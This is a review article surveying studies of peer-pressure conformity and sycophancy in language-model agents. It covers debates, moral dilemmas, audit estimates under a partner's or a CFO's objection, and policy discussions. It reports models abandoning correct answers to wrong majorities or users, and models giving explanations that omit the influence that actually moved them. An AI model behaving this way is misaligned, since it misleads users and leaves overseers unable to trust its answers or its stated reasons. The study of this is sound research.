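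Most models withstood one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy collapsed at three, when the wrong peers became a majority. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern as GPT-4o but declined slightly faster. Qwen2.5 7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku instead lost accuracy steadily from the first wrong peer. Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell the furthest, to below 10% with five wrong peers. Reasoning before answering did not prevent the collapse. When o4-mini, a reasoning model, made the decision among GPT-4o peers, its accuracy also dropped sharply with three wrong peers.

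How accuracy declined as the number of wrong peers grew depended on the type of question. In one version of BBQ, the text lacks the information needed to answer, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown. On these questions, the deciding agents resisted one or two wrong peers but gave way quickly at three. In the other version, the text identifies the right person. Accuracy on those questions began to fall with the first wrong peer but declined more gradually.

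These collapses are weaker evidence of conformity than they look. Ko and colleagues told the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to integrate their perspectives. The agent did not first give its own answer. A program that counted votes would also fail when three of five peers were wrong, and it would be following its instructions. When the researchers asked a Qwen2.5 14B agent to explain one such mistake, it cited the majority of the responses. The result is still a warning for anyone who builds a system this way, but it measures how an agent combines other agents' answers more than whether it abandons its own.

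Even agents that seem to be taking a vote can be swayed by how long a peer's argument is and which model wrote it, as well as by how many peers agree. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single wrong peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost about 3 to 4 points of accuracy on BBQ. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the questions whose text contained the answer, and almost nothing on the others. In one hand-picked example, a Qwen2.5 7B agent rejected the correct answer of four peers running on its own model and followed one wrong peer running on Qwen2.5 14B. In the wider tests, groups of wrong peers also did more harm when they ran on the larger Qwen model.

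### What one ally changes

Asch's subjects yielded far less often when they had one ally. Three studies from 2026 tested whether an ally has the same effect on language models, and their results conflict.

Wang and Koch found the largest effect. They used 78 moral dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether a young adult or a parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. An agent first rated its preference from 1 to 7, with each end of the scale meaning a strong preference for one option. Three peers then argued in turn for positions the researchers had fixed, either on the agent's side of the scale or on the opposite side, and the agent answered again. All four agents ran on the same model.

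The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent ended with less than a 50% probability on its original number.

| Model | Three supporters | Two supporters, one opponent | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 43.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 52.2 |
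| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18.2 | 19.7 | 55.8 | 90.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 35.2 | 65.5 | 85.1 | 93.0 |

Wang and Koch call the first five models more capable and the last two less capable. Against three opponents, the more capable models gave up their number in 41.5% of trials on average, and the less capable ones in 91.5%. With one supporter and two opponents, those averages fell to 7.3% and 69.1%.

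Replacing an opponent with a supporter also leaves the agent with one fewer opponent, which could account for some of the drop, though probably not much of it for the more capable models. GPT-4o gave up its number less often against two opponents than against one, but far more often against three, when it had no supporters left. The two less capable models came closer to a steady decline, losing some confidence with each extra opponent.

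Wang and Koch call these percentages conformity rates, but they count any loss of confidence in the original number, including a move from 5 to 6 on the same side of the scale. The figures are therefore better read as upper limits on conformity. This broad measure probably explains why GPT-4o abandoned its number more often with three supporters than with one. Supporters did not always name the same number, so perhaps they pulled the agent towards a stronger version of its own view. The comparison between capable and less capable models is also weak because one group has only two models and, as Wang and Koch point out, capability is confounded with release date in their sample.

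The effect was smaller on factual questions. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct one lowered conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU, from 54.8% to 46.0% on GPQA, and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA.

Here, too, the ally replaced one of the wrong peers. If the MMLU rate rose in a straight line from 11.2% with one wrong peer to 22.8% with four, it would be about 19% with three, and roughly half of the 7.5-point drop would come from having one fewer wrong peer. This is only a rough estimate, because the study did not test three wrong peers without an ally.

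Hussain and Nielbo tested a dissenter who broke the majority's unanimity with a different wrong answer. On MMLU, this raised average Resistance by only 1.5 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, and it lowered Resistance in 14 of the 23 models. They conclude that a dissenter helps because of what it contributes, and that breaking unanimity is not enough. This seems right for exam questions, since a correct ally reintroduces the right answer and a model might follow the ally just as it might otherwise follow the majority.

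Soffer and colleagues found that having one ally did not reduce conformity on average. Across their 12 models, conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1% with an ally, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger models conformed slightly less, while five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters conformed more. Conformity rose by 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 4.1 in Qwen2.5-14B.

| Study | Who faced the pressure | Conformity without an ally | Conformity with one ally |
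|---|---|---|---|
| Asch, 1951 | People | About 32% | About 5.5% |
| Wang and Koch, July 2026 | Five more capable models, moral dilemmas | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| Wang and Koch, July 2026 | Two less capable models, moral dilemmas | 91.5% | 69.1% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, August 2026 | 23 open-weight models, MMLU | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Soffer and colleagues, September 2026 | 12 open-weight models, nine tasks | 13.3% | 14.1% |

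Some of the disagreement probably comes from group size. One ally was a third of the peers in the moral dilemmas and a quarter in Hussain and Nielbo's test, but a much smaller share of the seven-peer groups that Soffer and colleagues used. The ally in the moral dilemmas also gave two or three sentences of argument, while the allies in the exam tests only stated an answer. A conformity rate of 13.3% also has less room to fall than one of 41.5%. An ally's label, such as its group or model family, might also change its effect.

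Model size is probably also part of the explanation. Hussain and Nielbo tested only models with at least 14 billion parameters, and in the other two studies, the models that an ally failed to help were mainly smaller ones. For example, Qwen2.5 7B, which was in both of those studies, yielded more with an ally on the exam questions and only slightly less on the moral dilemmas.

Phi-4's results are a reason not to generalize further. It was one of the more resistant models in Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU test, but against three opponents in a moral dilemma, it gave up its original number 90.2% of the time. The two measures are different, but these results make it hard to call Phi-4 either resistant or people-pleasing.

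### A dissenter among silent sympathisers

An ally helps an agent keep a position it has already taken. A dissenter may also face a group in which most members privately agree with it but go along with a norm in public because they believe the others support it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A single objection can then have a large effect if it shows members that others share their view.

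YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, simulated this situation with language models. Each of 100 scenarios described a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week, and who had endorsed it. Twenty agents running on the same model discussed it. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy, and why, and told the other four to share their genuine support. The prompts also told the 16 opponents that most people seemed to be in favour, and that their goal was to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

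After two rounds of discussion, the software inserted a message from a dissenter who admitted having serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Two more rounds followed. YS counted dissent as having spread if the share of agents voicing opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points.

YS defines conformity unusually, as the share of the 16 opponents whose public statements were supportive or neutral, so an agent could count as conforming without changing its answer or endorsing the policy. The prompt also assigned the agents their beliefs, though YS did check these by asking each agent privately before the discussion what it truly thought. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of how a model plays a character with a secret opinion than to a test of whether it abandons its own answer.

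| Model | Conformity, full prompt (%) | Without the goal of fitting in (%) | Also without the text about others' support (%) | Scenarios in which dissent spread, full prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2 | 52.4 | 53.3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6 | 72.3 | 69.1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 6 |
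| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 91.6 | 0 |

With the full prompt, public conformity ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7. It was highest in scenarios about personal relationships (96% on average) and lowest in political ones (78%). The strength of the endorsement made little difference, so a casual remark by a few peers produced about as much conformity as an order from leadership.

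The agents had been told to fit in. To test how much this affected the results, YS replaced that goal with a neutral instruction. Conformity fell by 37 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 22 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a good part of these models' conformity came from following the prompt. Conformity hardly changed for Kimi-K2.7 and rose by 11 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Also removing the text about other people's support made little further difference.

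YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction between agents, because 52% to 92% of the opponents still conformed without either component. The evidence does not fully support this. The shorter prompt still described who had endorsed the policy, and four agents still had instructions to support it. More importantly, a neutral statement still counted as conformity, so a model that politely presents both sides of most policies could score high without being influenced by anyone. Having each agent make its public statement before it saw any others would show how much of the conformity depends on peers.

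The scoring adds some uncertainty because a program classified the statements by looking for words such as "concerns" or "makes sense". In a check on GPT-4o-mini, it agreed with human judgments 82% of the time and found less conformity than people did (57.8% against 70.1%). The program therefore didn't overstate conformity for that model, but its error was about as large as many of the differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odd rise might be real or might come from a change in its wording.

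The models' responses to the dissenter's message varied more than their responses to the original pressure. The message spread dissent in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Kimi-K2.7. Public conformity fell from 87% to 58% among the GPT-4o agents but barely changed among the Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi-K2.7 agents. These agents still had the instruction to fit in, so some of the models that ignored the dissenter may only have been following that instruction.

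YS also tried two stronger messages on four of the models. In one, the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who shared its concerns. Dissent then spread in 64% of scenarios for GPT-4o and in 47% for Llama 3.3 70B, up from 9%. In the other, the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy. This was true and should have been the strongest evidence, but dissent spread less often than after the vaguer claim, in 25% of scenarios for GPT-4o and 36% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini stayed between 8% and 14% whatever the dissenter said, and Kimi-K2.7 stayed at zero.

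Llama 3.3 70B would seem unresponsive to dissent if YS had tried only the original message. It apparently responded only when told that others agreed with the dissenter. This fits the idea behind pluralistic ignorance, but doesn't explain why a poll showing the same thing was less persuasive.

### Yielding and listening are separate

The four models that conformed most in YS's tests (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi-K2.7) were also the four in which the original message spread dissent least often. GPT-4o somewhat resembles a thoroughly people-pleasing model, which would give in to the majority and then be easy for a dissenter to win back, but most of the models that YS tested do not.

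The two tendencies may therefore be related, but neither can be used as a measure of the other. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by less than three points in public conformity but by 42 points in how often dissent spread. Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi-K2.7 differed by less than two points in conformity, but the claim of hidden supporters moved one of them in almost half of the scenarios and the other in none.

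The moral dilemmas show the same pattern. GPT-4o gave up its position more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 when all three peers opposed it (43.2% against 37.0%), but less often when it had one supporter (2.9% against 8.6%). Which model ranks as more resistant therefore depends on whether the test includes an ally.

GPT-4o is the only model version that appears in both studies, and a lone peer strongly affected it in each, which hints at a consistent tendency. For the other models, a test against a unanimous majority doesn't show how they would respond if a single peer disagreed with that majority.

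## Does each model have a stable conformity profile?

Calling a model "resistant" predicts that it will yield to peer pressure less than other models in future tests. The prediction holds only if models rank in roughly the same order across tasks, kinds of discussion and sources of pressure. The label is still useful if every model yields more on hard questions, as long as the same models yield most. For it to apply to a developer's next release, the new version must also behave like the last one.

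A model can have a conformity profile even if it follows others in one situation and ignores them in another, as long as it does the same each time someone repeats the test.

### From one task to another

The simplest check is to rank the same models on two tasks and compare the orders. The rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Hussain and Nielbo ranked their 23 open-weight models by how often a unanimous wrong group overturned a correct answer. The orders on MMLU and GPQA, both multiple-choice, had a rank correlation of 0.97. The order on SimpleQA, which offers no options, was less similar, with correlations of 0.74 with MMLU and 0.65 with GPQA.

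Hussain and Nielbo conclude that resistance to peer pressure is not a fixed trait of a model. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, for example, yielded less than any other model tested on both multiple-choice sets but gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

They are right if "fixed" means the same everywhere, but a correlation of 0.74 is still fairly strong. Someone who knew only the MMLU order could guess the SimpleQA order much better than chance. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because both tests used the same peers, the same script and the same one-letter answers. It shows that harder questions raise the rates without changing the order much, but not that the order would hold on a different kind of test.

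Studies of sycophancy, where the pressure comes from a user, cover a wider range of tasks. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off. A user asked each of 200 questions and then pushed for a particular answer three times. If the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The researchers counted how often the model ended up endorsing the user's answer, excluding conversations in which it had endorsed that answer before any pressure.

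The models endorsed the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting it meant combining at least four clues. On personal choices, they endorsed it in 77.0%. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted each outcome from the type of task, the model and the style of pressure. Its fit was 0.523 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Removing the type of task cost 0.485 of that fit, removing the identity of the model cost 0.139, and removing the style of pressure cost 0.009. (The losses add up to more than the total because each removal also discards the factor's interactions with the others.)

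The task was a much better predictor of whether a model would yield than which model it was. But the size of that difference depends on which tasks the researchers chose. A set that ranges from plain facts to personal choices, where agreeing with the user is often harmless, will almost certainly produce a large task effect. The result is a good reason not to quote a single conformity rate for a model, but it does not show that the models' ranking changes from one task to the next.

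### The same models in two kinds of debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the models and questions the same and changed only how the models took turns. The questions were 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose the posts from early 2025 on which commenters disagreed most. The models had to choose one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not, everyone is, nobody is, or more information is needed.

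The three main models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced. They were instructed to make finding the correct verdict their first priority, and to change their verdict if necessary but not just to reach consensus.

In the synchronous version, two models gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time. If they disagreed, each saw what the other had written and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 rarely revised its verdict, doing so on 3.1% of the dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% (six dilemmas) against Gemini. Claude revised 28.2% against GPT-4.1 and 34.1% against Gemini, while Gemini revised 41.2% against GPT-4.1 and 33.3% against Claude.

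These rates are calculated over all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the two models agreed from the start and had nothing to revise. GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed on 33.9% of the dilemmas. Claude revised its answer in about 83% of those cases, and GPT-4.1 in about 9%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 46.4% of the dilemmas. Gemini revised its answer in about 89% of those cases, and GPT-4.1 in about 1%.

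A model can revise its verdict without conforming, though. In its debates with GPT-4.1, Gemini revised its verdict on 41.2% of the dilemmas, but the two reached agreement after the first round on only 29.0%. So on at least 12% of the dilemmas, Gemini changed its verdict and still ended up disagreeing with GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in the round-robin version, where the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of the debates, up from 66% when the two answered simultaneously. Gemini also agreed immediately about 90% of the time when it spoke second. But when GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed immediately in only 40% of the debates. This is well below 66%, so Claude seems to have disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it had seen GPT-4.1's verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen do not comment on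 this, and part of the gap may come from differences between the two prompts.

To separate inertia from conformity, they fitted an equation to all the debates. It gives each possible verdict $v$ a score, which depends on the model $m$, the dilemma $d$ and the verdicts given so far:

$$\text{Score}_v = L_{m,v} + S_{d,v} + I_m R_v + P_m E_v + W_m C_v$$

Here $L_{m,v}$ is the model's general liking for the verdict, and $S_{d,v}$ is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The inertia bonus $I_m$ counts only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round ($R_v$ is 1 if it did and 0 if not). The last two terms measure conformity, adding $P_m$ for each of the $E_v$ times the verdict appeared in earlier rounds and $W_m$ for each of the $C_v$ agents that have already given it in the current round. The softmax, a standard formula, then turns the five scores into probabilities.

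Each parameter can be converted into an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict. The odds are the probability that the model gives the verdict divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each agent earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
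| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

A verdict that a model would otherwise give 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. If one agent has already given that verdict in the current round, GPT-4.1's odds of giving it rise to 0.25 × 9.20 = 2.3, or a probability of 70%. Gemini's probability rises to 57%, and Claude's stays at about 20%.

GPT-4.1 thus had both the strongest inertia and the strongest conformity of the three models. This could be because it follows others before it has given a verdict and sticks to its own verdict afterwards. In the first round of a round-robin debate, the model that speaks second has no verdict of its own to repeat. But this can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 also revised its own earlier verdicts more often in round-robin than in synchronous debates. In debates among all three models, this happened especially when it spoke directly after Claude. Perhaps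 it gives extra weight to whatever it has read most recently.

Gemini appears to follow a different pattern. Its odds ratio for verdicts from earlier rounds is almost exactly 1, so the equation explains its many revisions in synchronous debate by weak inertia rather than by its opponent's verdict. This is consistent with how often Gemini changed its verdict without reaching agreement.

The study's earlier abstract, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, describes GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the other models. That is a fair description of its inertia, but it doesn't work as a general label, because GPT-4.1 nearly always agrees with the first speaker when it speaks second in a round-robin debate.

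Sachdeva and van Nuenen also checked whether models that came to agree on a verdict gave similar reasons. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. The arguments may have persuaded the models, or a model that switches to a verdict may just give the usual reasons for it.

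The researchers ran each debate only once, so the result for any single dilemma could easily change if it were rerun, but the differences between models are much too large for that to matter. The exact odds ratios are less certain because they shifted when the researchers added terms to the equation, although the relative differences between models mostly stayed the same.

### Bosses, colleagues and clients

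*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) changed who applied the pressure. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. The manufacturer's management had recorded a low figure, while the audit team expected a higher one.

After the model gave its estimate, a second message told it that a reviewer considered the figure too high or too low, without giving reasons or new evidence. The reviewer was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, an associate from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO), who would normally prefer a low figure. The reviewers are all human characters, and only one objects at a time, so the experiment tests how models respond to different sources of pressure but doesn't measure conformity to other agents.

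Wang ran the test in October 2026 on twelve settings, each combining one model with one level of reasoning. For nine of these, the table shows the percentage of trials in which the model changed its estimate at all. The percentages are calculated from the published results, pooling the "too high" and "too low" messages. In the control condition, the second message thanked the model and asked it to confirm its assessment or revise it if appropriate.

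| Model | Control | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol (low effort) | 3 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 56 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8 | 88 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 | 97 | 68 | 72 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0 | 100 | 75 | 97 | 3 |
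| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 8 | 100 | 69 | 97 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 44 | 96 | 88 | 99 | 26 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the clearest case against giving each model a single label. It changed its estimate in 88% of trials when the partner objected, but in only 3%, below the control rate, when a fellow associate used the same words. It would look people-pleasing or resistant depending on which of the two a test included.

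Sonnet 5.5 is also something of an exception. Across all twelve settings, the orders under pressure from the partner and from the fellow associate have a rank correlation of about 0.72, and Sonnet 5.5 causes more of the mismatch than any other setting. GPT-6 Astra was at or near the bottom whoever objected, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B were always among the models that moved most in response to the partner, the colleague and the outside reviewer. (Qwen3.8-27B also changed its estimate in 44% of control trials, so much of its movement may have had nothing to do with pressure.)

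The CFO influenced the models far less than the other three did. Wang had expected the models to distinguish between people inside and outside the audit firm, but the outside reviewer influenced them about as much as the colleague did. Wang concludes that influence depends on whether the person objecting has a stake in the result. That seems reasonable, since an auditor should discount a client's unsupported opinion. A model's low rate of yielding can therefore reflect who is objecting and not a general resistance to pressure. When the models received documents supporting management's figure before making their first estimate, their estimates were significantly lower in all but one setting.

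Small changes in wording also had a large effect, which suggests that how far a model's estimates move under pressure is not a stable trait. When the partner simply objected, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates moved by 25% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. They moved by only 10% when the partner made the same objection and added an irrelevant sentence saying that a team meeting had moved to Thursday and that someone had booked a conference room. The added sentence reduced the movement from 31% to 9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 12% to 3% for GPT-6 Luna.

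### Does pleasing users predict yielding to peers?

If yielding were a general trait, models that give in to users should also give in to other agents. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this on 15 models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, InternLM and GLM. Using questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they measured how often each model gave in to one authoritative user who was wrong, and how often to three agents who agreed on a wrong answer.

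Models that gave in more to the user did tend to give in more to the agents. The best-fitting line was

$$\text{Conformity rate} \approx 0.84 \times \text{Sycophancy rate} + 0.08$$

so a model that gave in to the user 20% of the time would be expected to give in to the agents about 25% of the time. The line accounts for 31% of the variation in conformity between models (p = 0.03), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. With only 15 models, that estimate is very imprecise. A 95% interval calculated from these figures runs from about 0.06 to 0.83, or from almost no relation to a strong one.

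Zhang and Chen argue that yielding to a user and yielding to a group also share a mechanism. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B just before each model answered. In all three, pressure from a user and pressure from a group shifted this activity in broadly similar directions. They call the shared region a "compliance subspace".

Both kinds of pressure put the same thing in the prompt, a wrong answer that someone endorses. The activity might shift in a similar direction if the wrong answer appeared there without any social source, but this was not tested. A model that is unsure of its answers will also give in more easily to anyone, so uncertainty could produce the correlation between the two rates even if the model had no general tendency to please.

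The correlation also doesn't capture that Qwen2.5-7B gave in noticeably more to the group than to the single user, though Zhang and Chen describe it as relatively robust overall. Under strong group pressure, the probability that it gave in stayed above 60% even on the questions where it had been almost certain of the right answer. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more to AI peers than to human ones, which also suggests that the source of the pressure matters. For now, a sycophancy score is weak evidence about how a model will respond to its peers, and it can't replace testing the model with them.

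### What models write about their reasons

Some claims about which models are people-pleasing rest on the models' own explanations. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) put six agents running on the same model into a round-robin discussion with four rounds. The agents rated their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 7 and gave a one-sentence reason each time. A judge model then sorted the reasons into categories, including peer pressure.

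It placed 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude in that category, along with 42.7% from Llama, 24.8% from GPT, 10.1% from Qwen, 4.3% from DeepSeek and 0.2% from Gemini. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that Claude is the most people-pleasing model and Gemini the most independent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found nearly the opposite in their round-robin debates, where Claude ignored earlier speakers' verdicts and Gemini followed them.

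The two studies may not contradict each other, because they tested different versions of Claude and Gemini. *MAEBE* used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, while the debates used the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither result can be generalized to all Claude or Gemini models.

Qwen2.5-7B allows a better comparison, because Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas also used a scale from 1 to 7. Against three opponents, it lost confidence in its original number more often than any other model they tested. Yet in *MAEBE*, only about a tenth of its responses cited peer pressure. Wang and Koch's measure is broad, and the two studies set up their discussions differently, but a model that yields that easily would presumably cite peer pressure more often if its explanations were a good guide to its behaviour.

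In Wang's audit experiment, too, models that revised an estimate after an objection usually justified the new figure from the case materials, and they mentioned the objector in only a minority of cases. Someone reading only their explanations would have missed most of the influence. The percentages in *MAEBE* are better read as a measure of how openly a model refers to the group. Claude 3.5 Haiku may simply have been more willing to write that it was moving towards a consensus.

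### Relatives and successors

Developers usually sell several models at once and replace them often, so a profile shared by a whole family would be convenient. The missing-word tests by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou included two models from each of three providers. The table covers the questions where ten participants all favoured a new word close in meaning to the model's favourite.

| Provider | Shift of the more resistant model | Shift of the other model | Average |
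|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 33 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 23 |
| OpenAI | 27 (GPT-6-Sol) | 35 (GPT-6-Luna) | 31 |
| Google | 10 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 63 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 37 |

The providers' averages differ by 14 percentage points, while Google's two models differ by 53. A builder who knew only that a model came from Google could have predicted almost nothing about how much it conformed. The order of OpenAI's two models also reversed between conditions. GPT-6-Sol conformed less than GPT-6-Luna here, but much more (68 points against 36) when the participants favoured a word that the model had also written itself.

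Wang tested four of these six models in the same month, so the results can be roughly compared, although the tasks were very different. Claude Sonnet 5.5 conformed nearly as much as GPT-6-Luna when other participants preferred a similar word. In the audit, it responded less than GPT-6-Luna to a colleague and more to a partner. The reasoning settings may have differed between the two experiments, but the results still make it hard to give Sonnet 5.5 a single label.

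The evidence on how conformity changes when a developer replaces a model is mixed, and there is less of it than for models sold at the same time. On BenchForm, the conformity rate when the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer was 14.7% for Llama-3-70B and 9.2% for its successor, Llama-3.1-70B, so the update changed little. In Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas, GPT-5.4 lost confidence in its numerical answer in 60.2% of trials against three opponents, compared with 43.2% for GPT-4o, and it was also far less likely to defend a planted answer. Someone building a system with GPT-4o could not have assumed that either tendency would carry over to GPT-5.4.

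Even a single version of a model may not respond consistently. Wang ran the plain objections on the three Claude models twice, through two of Anthropic's interfaces. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same results both times, but the share of trials in which Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its estimate was 8 percentage points higher in the second run, a statistically significant difference. Wang ties each profile to a dated version of a model and recommends repeating the test after every update.

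### Patterns that do persist

Despite these reversals, there is some evidence for stable profiles. None of the rank correlations between tasks or sources of pressure is close to zero, and the most and least conforming models tend to remain so. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest average shift for every kind of word that moved any model away from its favourite. GPT-6 Astra almost never changed its estimate, regardless of who objected.

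Sachdeva and van Nuenen also rewrote the instructions to tell their models to value consensus as much as correctness. All three models then revised more of their verdicts in synchronous debate. GPT-4.1's rate rose most, but it still revised far fewer verdicts than Claude or Gemini, as one would expect if the models had stable differences within that type of debate.

The most persistent difference between models in the audit experiment was the direction in which they changed their estimates. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes raised an estimate, which was the more cautious direction, when told that it was too low, but rarely lowered one when told that it was too high. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning moved both ways, as did Claude Sonnet 5.5 under pressure from the partner. For most models, this difference held regardless of who objected and whether the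 model had seen supporting documents. GPT-6 Sol moved mainly upward with reasoning off, at low effort and at high effort.

A pattern like this is more useful than a general label because it predicts how the model will respond in a particular situation. A reviewer who only asks GPT-6 Luna whether its estimate is too low will push it towards caution, while one who asks whether the estimate is too high will usually have no effect. Likewise, "follows earlier speakers but keeps its own verdict when everyone answers at once" describes GPT-4.1 much better than "resistant" or "people-pleasing".

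A few models behave consistently across studies. DeepSeek-V3.2 is probably the best example of a resistant model, at least on moral questions. In further debates run by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, it seldom revised its verdict in synchronous discussion. In round-robin discussion, each earlier speaker who gave a verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek-V3.2 would give the same one. In Wang and Koch's tests against three opponents, it was the second most resistant of seven models. But two studies are little evidence, and both used moral questions, so the model could behave differently on factual ones.

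A model that often changes its answers isn't necessarily people-pleasing. In synchronous debates, Llama-3.1-8B revised 45% of its verdicts, more than any other model Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, but it didn't reliably move towards its partner's answers. Between 28 and 31% of its debates ended without agreement, compared with 8 to 15% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

### GPT-4o-mini under two labels

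GPT-4o-mini looks people-pleasing in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's test, where it switched more readily than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but resistant in the simulated policy discussions by YS, where it had the lowest public conformity of eight models.

The results conflict partly because the tests measured conformity differently. The first counted switches between "Yes" and "No", while the second counted an agent as conforming if it didn't publicly voice its assigned opposition. The program that scored the second test also found less conformity in GPT-4o-mini than human readers did, so GPT-4o-mini's lead over the next model may be smaller than it looks or may not exist. Since the two studies compared GPT-4o-mini with different models, it could be easier to sway than Gemini 1.5 Flash but harder to sway than the other seven models in the policy discussions.

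GPT-4o-mini may also have been responding to whether the prompt included reasons. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave it only its previous answer, while YS gave it a private opinion and the reasons for it. The model might abandon a bare answer quite easily but keep one that comes with an argument. That would be a stable profile, but neither label would describe it. A researcher could check by rerunning Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's test with a sentence of reasons added to the previous answer.

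## Why do models differ?

In experiments, models give in to peer pressure more often on harder questions. Many also give in more when the prompt tells them that others will see or judge their answer, and some give in far more often when they cannot see their own earlier answer.

It is harder to explain why one model yields more than another in the same situation. The usual suggestions are that the more resistant model knows more, is larger or was trained differently. Researchers can't easily vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the evidence is mostly correlations across one or two dozen models.

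### Knowing the answer

Models that answer more questions correctly on their own tend to give up a smaller share of those answers when faced with a wrong majority. Across 23 open-weight models, Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation between accuracy and conformity of −0.64 on MMLU, −0.49 on GPQA and −0.17 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA correlation may be weak because all the models did so badly that their accuracy hardly differed. Even on MMLU, accuracy accounts for only about 41% of the variation in conformity between models.

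Lucky guesses probably don't explain much of this, because the correlation was still −0.62 on MMLU and −0.40 on GPQA among answers that models had kept despite one wrong peer.

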